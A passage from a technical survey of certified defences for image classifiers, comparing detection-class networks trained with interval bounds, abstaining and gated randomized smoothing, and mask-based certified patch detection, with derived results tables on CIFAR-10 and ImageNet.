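| −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Each margin alone can fall to −0.5, so neither output beats $k$ for every $z$. Their equally weighted average is 0.5 for every $z$, which certifies the input against $k$. Any weight $\eta$ from 0.25 to 0.75 gives a minimum of at least zero.

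The best mix has exactly the same worst case over the box as the either-or condition. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies because the box is convex and the mix is linear both in $\eta$ and in the hidden values. In the example, the larger of the two margins is smallest at $z=0$, where it is 0.5, the same value the equal mix gives. If the test fails on an input that is safe, it fails because the box contains points that no attack can reach.

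Setting $\eta=0$ turns the either-or test into the ordinary test for correct classification. On a fixed network, the either-or test can therefore certify every image that the ordinary test can, and perhaps more. Sheikholeslami and colleagues find the best $\eta$ exactly by sorting a list of candidate values. With $n$ values in the last hidden layer, this takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps.

### What the training rewards

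The certificates depend on a network whose alarms are in the right places. Sheikholeslami and colleagues train with a sum of three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{robust}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{robust or alarm}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{clean}}.$$

All three terms use cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the desired output. The term $L_{\text{robust}}$ is the worst penalty an attack can cause when the correct label is the only desired output. The term $L_{\text{robust or alarm}}$ takes the smaller of two penalties at each attacked point, one with the correct label as the desired output and one with the detection class, and the attacker picks the point where this smaller penalty is largest. The term $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary penalty on the unchanged image. Since nobody can compute the two worst cases exactly, training replaces them with upper bounds from IBP.

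A network that raised an alarm on every input would make the middle term almost zero. Raising $\lambda_1$ therefore makes detection easier to certify, but risks alarms on inputs the network should label. The other two terms counteract this because both penalise alarms on clean images. Raising $\lambda_2$ should improve accuracy on clean images and reduce false alarms, but training then puts less weight on resisting attacks.

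*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula but reports the opposite effect for $\lambda_2$. Larger values made networks more robust but lowered their clean accuracy. That effect fits the formula's definition of $\lambda_1$ better than that of $\lambda_2$, so the two symbols may have been swapped somewhere.

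Their training starts without the detection classes, then gradually raises the attack radius from zero to slightly more than the test radius, for example 8.8/255 for a test at 8/255. The bound for the middle term leaves out the detection classes when comparing the correct label with other classes, so a high detection score under attack does not increase that term, but a high score for a wrong label does.

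### Coverage gained and clean accuracy lost

At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues report a verified error of 63.63% and a clean error of 55.6%. Verified error is the share of test images without a certificate, so their method certified 36.37% of images. Plain interval bound propagation (IBP) training by Gowal and colleagues, which certifies correct classification, had a verified error of 67.96% at the same radius. The detection class thus raised the share of certified images by 4.3 percentage points, but clean error was about five points higher than the 50.51% that Baharlouei and colleagues list for plain IBP.

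At 16/255, the detector had a verified error of 67.92% and a clean error of 66.37%. Baharlouei and colleagues list 78.12% and 68.97% for plain IBP, so the detector certified ten percentage points more of the test images and also had a lower clean error. They also list CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with tighter linear bounds during training, with a verified error of 76.80% and a clean error of 66.06%. The comparison with CROWN-IBP is their best evidence that the detection class itself helps, because the detector's verified error was nearly nine points lower and its clean error was almost the same.

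*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that, with two classes, allowing a classifier to abstain can make it more robust only by worsening its performance on clean inputs, whatever abstention rule is used. The results at 8/255 look like that tradeoff. At 16/255, CROWN-IBP did better than the plain IBP network on both measures, so plain IBP was evidently not the best classifier available, and the results there do not contradict the tradeoff.

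### Certificates for images that set off the alarm

These comparisons also depend on how researchers count an alarm on a clean image. Baharlouei and colleagues define standard accuracy as the share of clean images with the correct label, so such an alarm adds to the clean error but not necessarily to the verified error. At 16/255, one of their networks has a clean error of 66.25% and a verified error of 64.57%, so at least 1.68% of the test images have a certificate even though the network does not label the clean image correctly.

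The network must raise an alarm on any clean image that is certified but not correctly labeled, because the certificate guarantees either the correct label or an alarm everywhere in the ball around the image, including at the image itself. The verified figure and the clean accuracy are therefore both upper limits on silent certified accuracy.

For the original network with one detection class, verified error on CIFAR-10 is higher than clean error at both radii. This is possible under either way of counting errors, so the figures do not show which was used. Tramèr interprets the results using a definition that counts every alarm on a clean image as an error. If the original count was looser, the silent certified accuracy was below 36.37% at 8/255 and below 32.08% at 16/255.

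Results on MNIST give some evidence for the looser count. At a radius of 0.4, Baharlouei and colleagues report a clean error of 4.74% and an attack success rate of 4.15% for the single-class network. An attacker who changes nothing succeeds on every clean digit that the network mislabels, so at least some of the clean errors must be false alarms, which the attack success rate leaves out.

Chen and colleagues list the 2021 network among the defences that allow alarms on barely changed inputs. Neither error figure measures how often these alarms occur.

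### Several detection classes

One detection class may be too simple for the variety of images that attacks produce. Baharlouei and colleagues illustrate this on a number line, where clean inputs cluster around 0 and attacked inputs around −10 and +10. With one detection class, a network without hidden layers can make only one cut on the line, so it misses one of the two attacked groups. If a third of the inputs are clean, the best such network is wrong about 34% of the time. With two detection classes, it can cut at −5 and +5, and the error falls below 1%.

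An extra layer could replace several detection classes with one by merging their scores, but every extra layer makes IBP's intervals looser. In a small test with 400 points, IBP certified 14 points through one of two detection classes and failed on 13. On an equivalent network with one more layer and a single detection class, it certified 8 points through that class and failed on 21.

The test for $M$ detection classes extends the mixing idea. It gives the true class and each detection class a weight, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1, and compares the blend with the wrong class $k$. The theorem is that the input is safe against $k$ if the best mix has a non-negative worst case:

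$$\max_{\eta}\;\min_{\underline{h}\le h\le\overline{h}}\Big(\eta_0 s_y+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\eta_m s_{\bot_m}-s_k\Big)\ge 0.$$

The inequality in the main text of the paper appears to have a sign slip, but the proof in its appendix gives this form.

Sorting no longer finds the best weights when there are several detection classes. Baharlouei and colleagues instead start with all the weight on the true class, find the worst point in the box for those weights, and shift weight towards the outputs that score well there. They then repeat this with the new weights. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of detection classes. Stopping early is safe because every choice of weights gives a valid bound; at worst, the certifier misses some certificates.

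#### Why the classes collapse

In a shallow CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy improved as the number of detection classes rose from one to four, then declined. With ten classes, the network did worse than with one. Several of the classes detected the same attacks, an effect Baharlouei and colleagues call model degeneracy.

In the number-line example, suppose both detection classes cover the right-hand side when training begins. Attacks around −10 then go undetected, and no small adjustment to either class fixes this, because one class would have to reverse direction completely. Since training proceeds by small adjustments, it settles on two copies of the same detector.

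To prevent this, Baharlouei and colleagues add a penalty based on the mixing weights. For a batch of images, let $\bar\eta_m$ be the average weight of output $m$ over all images and all wrong classes. The penalty is

$$\mu\sum_{m=0}^{M}\Big(\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{\gamma}{M+1}-\bar\eta_m\Big\}\Big)^2.$$

The penalty applies to an output only if its average weight is below the threshold set by $\gamma$, so it pushes idle classes into use without requiring that all of them be used equally. The strength of the penalty is set by $\mu$. Because the averages are taken across images, the algorithm has to choose the weights for a whole batch together, and it uses batches of at most 64. With this regularizer, performance stayed nearly constant from four to twenty detection classes. A designer can therefore use as many detection classes as there are labels instead of searching for the best number.

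#### Results on deeper networks

The appendix compares deeper networks on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Radius | Network | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Plain IBP | 50.51 | 68.44 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 54.02 | 66.94 |
| 8/255 | One detection class | 55.60 | 63.63 |
| 8/255 | Several, checked with IBP | 56.72 | 61.45 |
| 8/255 | Several, checked with β-CROWN | 56.72 | 57.55 |
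| 16/255 | Plain IBP | 68.97 | 78.12 |
| 16/255 | CROWN-IBP | 66.06 | 76.80 |
| 16/255 | One detection class | 66.37 | 67.92 |
| 16/255 | Several, checked with IBP | 66.25 | 64.57 |
| 16/255 | Several, checked with β-CROWN | 66.25 | 62.81 |

The table gives 68.44% for plain IBP at 8/255, slightly worse than the 67.96% that Gowal and colleagues achieved. β-CROWN is a slower and more exact verifier. When the intervals don't determine whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, β-CROWN splits the problem into two cases, and the ReLU is linear in each. $N$ such undecided units can produce $2^N$ cases, so the method takes too much computation to use during training.

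Baharlouei and colleagues report an improvement of more than five points over a single detection class on CIFAR-10. On the deeper networks, much of that improvement comes from changing the verifier. At 8/255, the extra classes lower the verified error by 2.2 points when IBP checks both networks, and switching to β-CROWN lowers it by another 3.9. The table has no β-CROWN result for the single-class network, whose verified error might also have fallen.

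The figure of 57.55% also seems inconsistent with another result in the paper. A standard attack at 8/255 succeeded on 60.29% of images against the paper's network, but an attack cannot succeed on more images than a sound verifier leaves uncertified. The clean error reported with the attack, 56.44%, differs slightly from the one reported with the 57.55% figure, so the tables may describe different networks, or they may count alarms on clean images differently. The IBP figure, 61.45%, is consistent with the attack result and is safer to rely on.

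### Classifiers without an alarm have caught up

The detection-class networks were compared with classifiers from 2019 and 2020. Training methods have improved since then, mostly by combining attacks with interval bound propagation (IBP). An attack finds one perturbed input, whose loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while IBP gives an upper bound. Training on a mix of the two bounds produces networks that are more accurate on clean images and can still be certified, though often only with a slow verifier.

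AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, adds a teacher to this blend. The teacher is a network with ordinary adversarial training, which resists attacks well but is practically impossible to certify. In their tests, the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A second network learns to give attacked images the same probabilities that the teacher gives their clean versions, while an IBP loss keeps the second network's intervals narrow. At 2/255, the second network reached 65.08% certified accuracy and 79.21% clean accuracy.

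*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) transfers the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. Over six training runs at 2/255, certified accuracy averaged 64.43% and clean accuracy 81.59%. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the methods that Melis and colleagues compare at 2/255, and De Palma's method has the highest clean accuracy.

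At 8/255, the newer classifiers and the older detectors can be compared directly. The figures below are accuracies in percent, so higher is better.

| System at 8/255 | What the certificate promises | Clean accuracy | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, retuned | correct label | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| AD-CERT | correct label | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | correct label | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| One detection class | correct label or alarm | 44.40 | 36.37 |
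| Several, checked with IBP | correct label or alarm | 43.28 | 38.55 |
| Several, checked with β-CROWN | correct label or alarm | 43.28 | 42.45 |

SortNet, which Melis and colleagues include in their comparison, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design. It certifies four percentage points more of the test images than the network with one detection class and labels ten points more of the clean images correctly. Its guarantee is also stronger, because certified images will be classified correctly, rather than either classified correctly or detected. De Palma notes that networks of this kind improve further with generated training data. AD-CERT, which uses ordinary ReLU layers, certifies half a point less of the test images than the network with one detection class but labels nine points more of the clean images correctly.

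At this radius, plain classifiers now do about as well as detectors. The only detector figure above SortNet's is the 42.45% from β-CROWN. That figure may include images that the detector flags even when they are clean, and it comes with a clean accuracy more than eleven points lower.

Better tuning accounts for much of the change. Plain IBP certified 32.04% of images at 8/255 in 2019 and certifies 35.28% after retuning, which removes three quarters of the single-class detector's original lead. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave each of four training methods 300 trials per benchmark and compared the best tradeoffs between clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP, produced some of the best tradeoffs. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. De Palma suspects that ReLU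 networks may have fundamental limits at those radii.

Small differences in these tables mean little. De Palma's average of 35.05% at 8/255 has a confidence interval of half a percentage point on either side. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were worse in every comparison, so the published accuracies of recent classifiers are probably somewhat too high.

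The detectors had their largest lead at 16/255, a radius not tested in the 2026 papers. But the half-radius construction turns a classifier certified at 8/255 into a detector certified at 16/255. Applied to SortNet, it would give 40.39%, which exceeds even the 37.19% certified with β-CROWN for several detection classes. The SortNet figure would also be silent certified accuracy, which gives no credit for alarms on clean images.

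Such a detector has to run a certifier on every input it receives. This takes little compute for a network with a known Lipschitz constant, but part of the certified accuracy of networks like AD-CERT comes from slow verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the best configurations of one method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 208 hours after they cut the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100. A network with a detection class avoids this computation because its alarm is one of its outputs.

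The comparison is also somewhat unfair to detection classes, because it sets networks from 2021 and 2023 against classifiers with several more years of tuning. Melis, De Palma and Kaulen compare only classifiers without an alarm, and none applies the newer training methods to a network with a detection class. Newer certified detectors work differently. For example, the Lipschitz-margin detectors that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues published in 2026 add an alarm to an already trained classifier.

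## Abstention in randomized smoothing

Certifiers based on interval bounds or Lipschitz constants are practical only for networks that suit those methods. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier of any size, and in 2019 it was the only certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet images. Its standard procedures can also output "abstain". Depending on the paper, this can mean that a vote was too close to call, that one part of the system cast no vote, or that an input failed a safety check, and each meaning leads to a different guarantee.

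### The majority label under noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary classifier $f$, called the base classifier. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in the input. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often to such noisy copies:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

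Suppose the most common label has probability $p$, and $p$ is above one half. Then $g$ gives the same label at every point whose $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

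The formula holds because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. If an attacker moves $x$ by a distance $d$, the cloud of noisy copies moves by $d$ as well, and most of it still covers the same ground. The worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Even then, the probability of the original label after the move is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

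which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$. In the example, a move of 1 reduces the probability from 99% to no less than 63%, and a move of 1.16 can reduce it to 50%. Nobody can improve the radius without knowing more about $f$ than $p$, since for any larger move some base classifier with the same $p$ would let the label change.

The base classifier must recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. Their ImageNet classifiers labelled 67% of clean images correctly at $\sigma=0.25$, 57% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 44% at $\sigma=1$.

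### One procedure to predict and another to certify

Cohen and colleagues estimate $p$ by sampling because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. They use two procedures, and both can abstain.

PREDICT only finds the label. It runs $f$ on noisy copies of $x$, counts the votes for the two most common labels, and uses a statistical test to check whether the leader's margin is too large to attribute to chance. If the margin is too small, PREDICT abstains. The probability that it returns any label other than $g(x)$ is at most $\alpha$, which researchers usually set to 0.001.

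CERTIFY also finds a radius. It guesses the winning label from 100 noisy copies, then uses 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower confidence bound on $p$, which it puts into the radius formula. If the label wins 99% of the votes at $\sigma=0.5$, the certified radius is about 1.15, slightly less than the 1.16 that an exact $p$ of 0.99 would give. CERTIFY abstains if the lower bound is one half or less. The probability that it returns a label and a radius that are not valid for $g$ is again at most $\alpha$.

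Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, a small fraction of other copies might not, so the lower bound on $p$ is only 0.99993. The radius then cannot exceed $3.81\sigma$, or 1.91 at $\sigma=0.5$. Cohen and colleagues list $\sigma=0.5$ as the best setting for a radius of 2 on ImageNet. This limit rules that out, so the entry is probably an error for $\sigma=1$.

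The two procedures differ greatly in speed. On ImageNet, certifying one image took 110 seconds, while PREDICT with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

### Abstaining because the vote is too close

When PREDICT abstains on a clean image, drawing more samples usually lets it return a label. At $\sigma=0.25$ on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on medical insurance records. At their highest noise level, increasing the samples from 1,000 to 5,000 cut abstentions from 8.12% to 3.63% and raised accuracy from 81.95% to 84.21%. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) suggests that abstentions may reduce the clean accuracy of smoothed classifiers more than wrong labels do.

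The certified radius describes $g$, an ideal classifier that never abstains, but a deployed system runs PREDICT, which can abstain. Suppose a clean image has the correct label $y$ and a valid radius $R$. At any attacked version within $R$, $g$ returns $y$, so PREDICT either returns $y$ or abstains, except with probability at most $\alpha$. If the system treats abstentions as alarms, this is certified detection. Papers on smoothing report certified accuracy as if the guarantee were certified correct classification, but that is true only of $g$, because PREDICT may abstain on the attacked image.

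Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could make PREDICT abstain most of the time even though $g$ is still correct. Moving an image almost as far as its certified radius can bring the top label's probability down to just over one half while raising the runner-up's to just under it. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a clear margin.

The worst-case formula gives that smaller radius. In the example with $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, if all the lost votes go to one other label, the radius depends on the number of samples. With 100 samples, a label needs at least 67 votes to pass the test at $\alpha=0.001$. It gets them at least 99.9% of the time if its probability is 80% or more, which holds up to a distance of about 0.74. With 10,000 samples, a probability of about 53% is enough, which holds up to 1.12. The deployed system therefore guarantees the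 correct label with high probability only up to 0.74 or 1.12, instead of 1.16. Between that distance and 1.16, it guarantees either the correct label or an alarm.

With enough samples, certified detection and certified correct classification nearly coincide. After an abstention, the defender can also draw more noise samples and vote again. But this lets attackers waste the defender's computing time, since going from 100 samples to 10,000 makes a prediction take a hundred times as much computation. An attacker who gets an input close enough to the decision boundary can make any fixed number of samples insufficient. The result is a denial of service, in which the system gives no wrong answers but abstains too often to be useful.

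### Base classifiers that cast no vote

Abstention has a different role in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). The system shows the base classifier one narrow strip of the image at a time and hides the rest. It has few enough strips to try every one, so the vote involves no sampling and the certificate has no failure probability.

Some strips of an image show only sky or grass. The base classifier votes for every label whose score is above a threshold, so it can abstain on such a strip. It can also vote for several labels at once. The full system still returns the label with the most votes and never raises an alarm, and its certificate guarantees correct classification.

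Abstaining helps because it keeps forced guesses on uninformative strips from reducing the correct label's lead. A patch can change only the votes of the strips it touches. If the patch is $m$ pixels wide and each strip is $s$ pixels wide, it touches $m+s-1$ strips. Each can switch its vote from the correct label to a rival, so the correct label needs a lead of $2(m+s-1)$ votes, plus one if the system would break a tie in the rival's favour. On a picture 32 pixels wide, with a patch of 5 pixels and strips of 4, the patch touches 8 of the 32 strips, so the lead must be at least 16. Suppose the correct label gets 20 votes, a rival gets 3, and the base classifier abstains on 9 strips. The lead is 17, which is enough. If the classifier had to guess on those 9 strips and chose the rival each time, the lead would fall to 8, which is too small.

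Levine and Feizi found that allowing abstention substantially improved the certificates on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Against 5-by-5-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, their best system certified 57.6% of images and correctly classified 83.8% of clean images. These abstentions occur inside the vote, so users never see them, and an attacker who causes them gains nothing unless the final label changes.

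### Alarms below a chosen radius

Smoothing can also provide the certifier for the half-distance construction. The system then returns the label if CERTIFY finds a radius of at least some threshold $r$ and raises an alarm otherwise. By the half-distance theorem, a clean image that receives a label has certified detection at every distance below $2r$.

Smoothing gives a more exact result for each image. Cohen and colleagues cite a later finding that moving an input by a distance $d$ changes $\Phi^{-1}$ of any label's probability by at most $d/\sigma$. Salman, Yang and colleagues use the same property to give a shorter proof of the radius formula in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

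It implies the following about a gate, leaving sampling error aside. Let a clean image have the correct label and a radius $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any wrong label has a probability of at most $1-p$, so its value of $\Phi^{-1}$ is at most $-R/\sigma$. After an attack at distance $d$, this value is at most $(d-R)/\sigma$. To pass the gate, the wrong label needs a value of at least $r/\sigma$, which is possible only if

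$$d\ge R+r.$$

The same calculation for the correct label shows that it still passes the gate as long as $d\le R-r$. The two distances always add up to $2R$, the same tradeoff as on the number line. For an image with $R=1.16$, the distances are:

| Gate threshold $r$ | Correct label, no alarm, up to | Correct label or alarm, up to |
|---|---|---|
| no gate | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 2.16 |

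The gate therefore makes denial of service easier. With a threshold of 1, an attacker may be able to trigger an alarm by moving this image by little more than 0.16, and an image whose own radius is exactly 1 may need almost no change. More samples can resolve an abstention caused by a close vote, but they do not help when an image is too close to the boundary to pass the gate. The operator has to send such an image to a person or another system.

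### What a gate would certify on ImageNet

Published certified accuracies are enough to calculate how well such a gate would perform, because certified accuracy at radius $r$ is also silent certified accuracy for detection at $2r$. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 19% at 2. At radius 1, a gate at 0.5 would give certified detection for 49% of images, compared with 37% for certified correct classification. At radius 2, a gate at 1 would give certified detection for 37%, compared with 19% for certified correct classification.

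These detection figures are derived, and none of the papers behind them tested a gate. The same calculation can be applied to later classifiers. Salman and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifier during training and trained it on the resulting images. The two newest systems use ideas from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to handle both the noise and the classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it, and trains the classifier on the cleaned copies that confuse it most. All figures are percentages of ImageNet test images.

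| Smoothed classifier | Radius | Certified detection with a gate (derived) | Certified correct classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 1 | 49 | 37 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2 | 37 | 19 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 3 | 29 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues | 1 | 56 | 45 |
| Salman and colleagues | 2 | 45 | 28 |
| Salman and colleagues | 3 | 38 | 20 |
| Lei and colleagues | 1 | 64.0 | 51.2 |
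| Lei and colleagues | 2 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1 | 74 | 64 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 2 | 64 | 40 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 3 | 56 | 29 |

The gain is 10 to 13 percentage points at radius 1 and 17 to 24 points at radius 2. This is much larger than the four-point gap between detection and classification on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, because certified accuracy under smoothing falls steeply as the radius grows. The gain is similar for smoothing on CIFAR-10, where Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 and 46.6% at 1. A gate would therefore add about 16 points at radius 1.

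Part of the gain comes from needing less noise. At $\sigma=0.25$, sampling limits the certified radius to about 0.95, so the classifier that Cohen and colleagues used for radius 0.5 can't certify correct classification at radius 1 for any image. They had to double the noise to $\sigma=0.5$, which reduced clean accuracy from 67% to 57%. A gate reaches radius 1 with the $\sigma=0.25$ classifier.

The highest figures are the least precise, because Hedayatnia and colleagues evaluated only 100 ImageNet images, while Lei and Cohen each used 500. Their certified accuracy falls by 16 points between radii 1.5 and 2, but by only 2 points between radii 2 and 2.5. A change of noise level explains some of this, but with so few images a difference of several points can be due to chance. The 24-point gap at radius 2 is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

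### False alarms, computation and failed runs

Like any detector built this way, the gate has a clean accuracy no higher than the certified accuracy at its threshold. With the 2019 classifier at $\sigma=0.25$ and a threshold of 0.5, clean accuracy falls from 67% to 49%. The system raises a false alarm on 18% of all clean images, or about 27% of those the classifier labels correctly. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a threshold of 1, clean accuracy falls from 57% to 37%.

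Newer classifiers cause considerably fewer false alarms. The system by Hedayatnia and colleagues that certifies radii up to 1.5 has a clean accuracy of 79%. A threshold of 0.5 would lower this to 74%, so only about 6% of the correctly labelled images would cause false alarms. A threshold of 1 would raise that share to about 19%.

Another drawback is computation, since the gate has to certify every input. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with up to 100,000 samples each, at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Some later methods are even slower. Lei and colleagues timed one diffusion-based system at 52 minutes for a single image, with only 10,000 samples.

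A gate needs far fewer samples, however, because it only has to establish that the radius is at least $r$, not measure it. If $r=2\sigma$, as in both gates from the 2019 figures, the top label needs a probability of at least 97.7%. At $\alpha=0.001$, 301 unanimous votes are enough to establish this. With a fixed sample of 1,000, up to 9 votes may go to other labels.

Using fewer samples causes more false alarms near the threshold. At $\sigma=0.25$ and $r=0.5$, an image needs a true radius of nearly 0.6 to pass at least half the time with 1,000 samples, compared with about 0.51 with 100,000. Lei and colleagues' results suggest that the loss in certified accuracy is small with a moderate number of samples. For one of their models, cutting the samples from 100,000 to 10,000 reduced the time per image from 53 seconds to 6, while certified accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.6% at radius 0.5 and from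 45.6% to 45.2% at radius 1.

*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, so no sampling is needed after training. It converts the predictions into certified radii by conformal calibration, a statistical method that checks past errors on a set of sample inputs. This may not be safe in a gate, which has to certify images chosen by an attacker, because conformal guarantees ordinarily apply only to new inputs drawn from the same source as the calibration inputs.

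Every run of CERTIFY can also fail. At $\alpha=0.001$, if an attack lies within the guaranteed distance, the gate accepts the attacked image with a wrong label with probability at most 0.1% per try. An attacker who can keep submitting images gets a new chance each time, and the probability of at least one success in 1,000 tries could be as high as 63%. This is the worst case, for images that barely pass the gate and attacks near the limit of $2r$. The probability is much lower for an image with a larger radius or for a smaller attack. All these probabilities assume that the attacker cannot predict the noise.

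*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a certified network that needs no sampling, argues that even a failure rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute. It also argues that a lower rate would take many more samples. For a gate with a threshold of $2\sigma$, reducing $\alpha$ to one in a million only raises the number of unanimous votes needed from 301 to 601, but no number of samples reduces the failure probability to zero.

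Passing the gate also doesn't prove that an image is clean. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that an attacked image can have its own certificate. An attacker who can move an image beyond the certified radius may reach a region where the wrong label is just as stable. In their view, only the absence of a certificate is reliable information in practice, and the gate acts on that absence. They also warn that certified radii help attackers by showing where adversarial inputs can and cannot be. A gate should therefore return only the label or the alarm, not the radius.

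### Published systems with a gate

The closest published system to such a gate labels individual pixels instead of whole images. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) smooth a segmentation network, which marks each pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. A pixel abstains unless its top label has a probability above a threshold $\tau$, which amounts to a gate on the radius with

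$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

Fischer and colleagues let a segmentation model abstain on individual pixels because some, especially along the edges of objects, have no stable label. Without abstention, one such pixel could prevent certification of the whole image. Each pixel also needs its own statistical test, and if each test fails with probability $\alpha$, some failures are almost certain among many thousands of tests. Fischer and colleagues correct for this with stricter tests, which cause extra abstentions. Their method can therefore abstain on a pixel either because the radius is too small or because there are too few samples to be sure. They report certified pixel accuracy of up to 88% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and up to 55% on the more varied Pascal Context images.

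According to their theorem as printed, a pixel that has a label on the clean image keeps that label under any attack within $r$. The proof shows only that the top label's probability stays above one half. The probability may still fall below $\tau$, in which case the pixel abstains, so the pixel has only certified detection. By the calculation above, though, this weaker guarantee holds at any distance below $2r$, twice the theorem's radius.

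*Robust and Accurate* (2022) also uses a selector to decide which inputs go to a smoothed classifier, but it sends the rest to an ordinary network with higher accuracy and no certificate. Clean accuracy can therefore stay high. In one configuration it is 97.0%, but only 11.8% of inputs are provably still sent to the smoothed classifier under any perturbation within a radius of 0.5.

This design also needs a certificate for the selector, because an attacker who changes the selector's choice gets an answer from the unprotected network. The system's certified radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the smoothed classifier's. A gate that raises an alarm needs no such certificate, because an attacker who makes the gate reject an input only triggers an alarm, which certified detection permits.

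## Patches: one mask to detect, two masks to recover

A defender can hide a patch by covering it with a blank rectangle. If the rectangle covers every pixel the attacker changed, the classifier receives the same input as it would for the clean image with the same rectangle. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so these defences try rectangles all over the image and compare the resulting labels. Certified detection needs only one rectangle at a time, while certified correct classification, which patch papers call certified recovery, needs two.

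### Covering masks

A masked copy is the image with one region blanked out. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) calls a set of masks "covering" if every patch the attacker may use lies entirely inside at least one of them. The obvious covering set has a patch-sized mask at every possible position. For a 32×32-pixel patch on a 224×224-pixel image, that takes 193 × 193 = 37,249 masks.

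Larger masks need fewer positions. Along one side of the picture, let masks of width $m$ start every $s$ pixels, and let the patch have width $p$. Counting pixels from zero, a patch that sticks out past the end of the first mask must start at pixel $m-p+1$ or later. If the second mask has already begun by then, it catches the patch, and the same holds for each later pair of neighbours. So the set is covering if

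$$m\ge p+s-1.$$

Xiang and colleagues normally use six mask positions along each side of the picture, or 36 masks. For a 32-pixel patch, their formula gives masks 64 pixels wide, each hiding about 8% of the picture. With two positions along each side, the four masks must be 128 pixels wide, and each hides about a third of the picture.

The certificates hold only for patches that the masks cover, so the defender has to assume a maximum size and shape. To allow for any rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels, however long and thin, Xiang and colleagues combined masks for six rectangles. On 500 ImageNet pictures, this lowered certified recovery to 49.8%, from 68.2% for a square patch of that area.

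### Detection with one mask

Write $x\odot m$ for the copy of $x$ under mask $m$. The detector runs a classifier $f$ on the incoming picture and on every masked copy, and raises an alarm if any copy's label differs from the unmasked one. A clean image $x$ with correct label $y$ has a detection certificate if it has one-mask agreement on the correct label:

$$f(x\odot m)=y\quad\text{for every mask } m \text{ in the covering set}.$$

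Suppose an attacker adds a patch and turns $x$ into $x'$. Some mask $m^*$ hides the whole patch, and the two pictures are identical everywhere else, so $x'\odot m^*=x\odot m^*$, and this masked copy gets the label $y$. If the unmasked picture $x'$ also gets $y$, the output is correct. If it gets any other label, that label differs from the masked copy's label, and the detector raises an alarm. This holds even if the attacker controls the labels of all the other copies.

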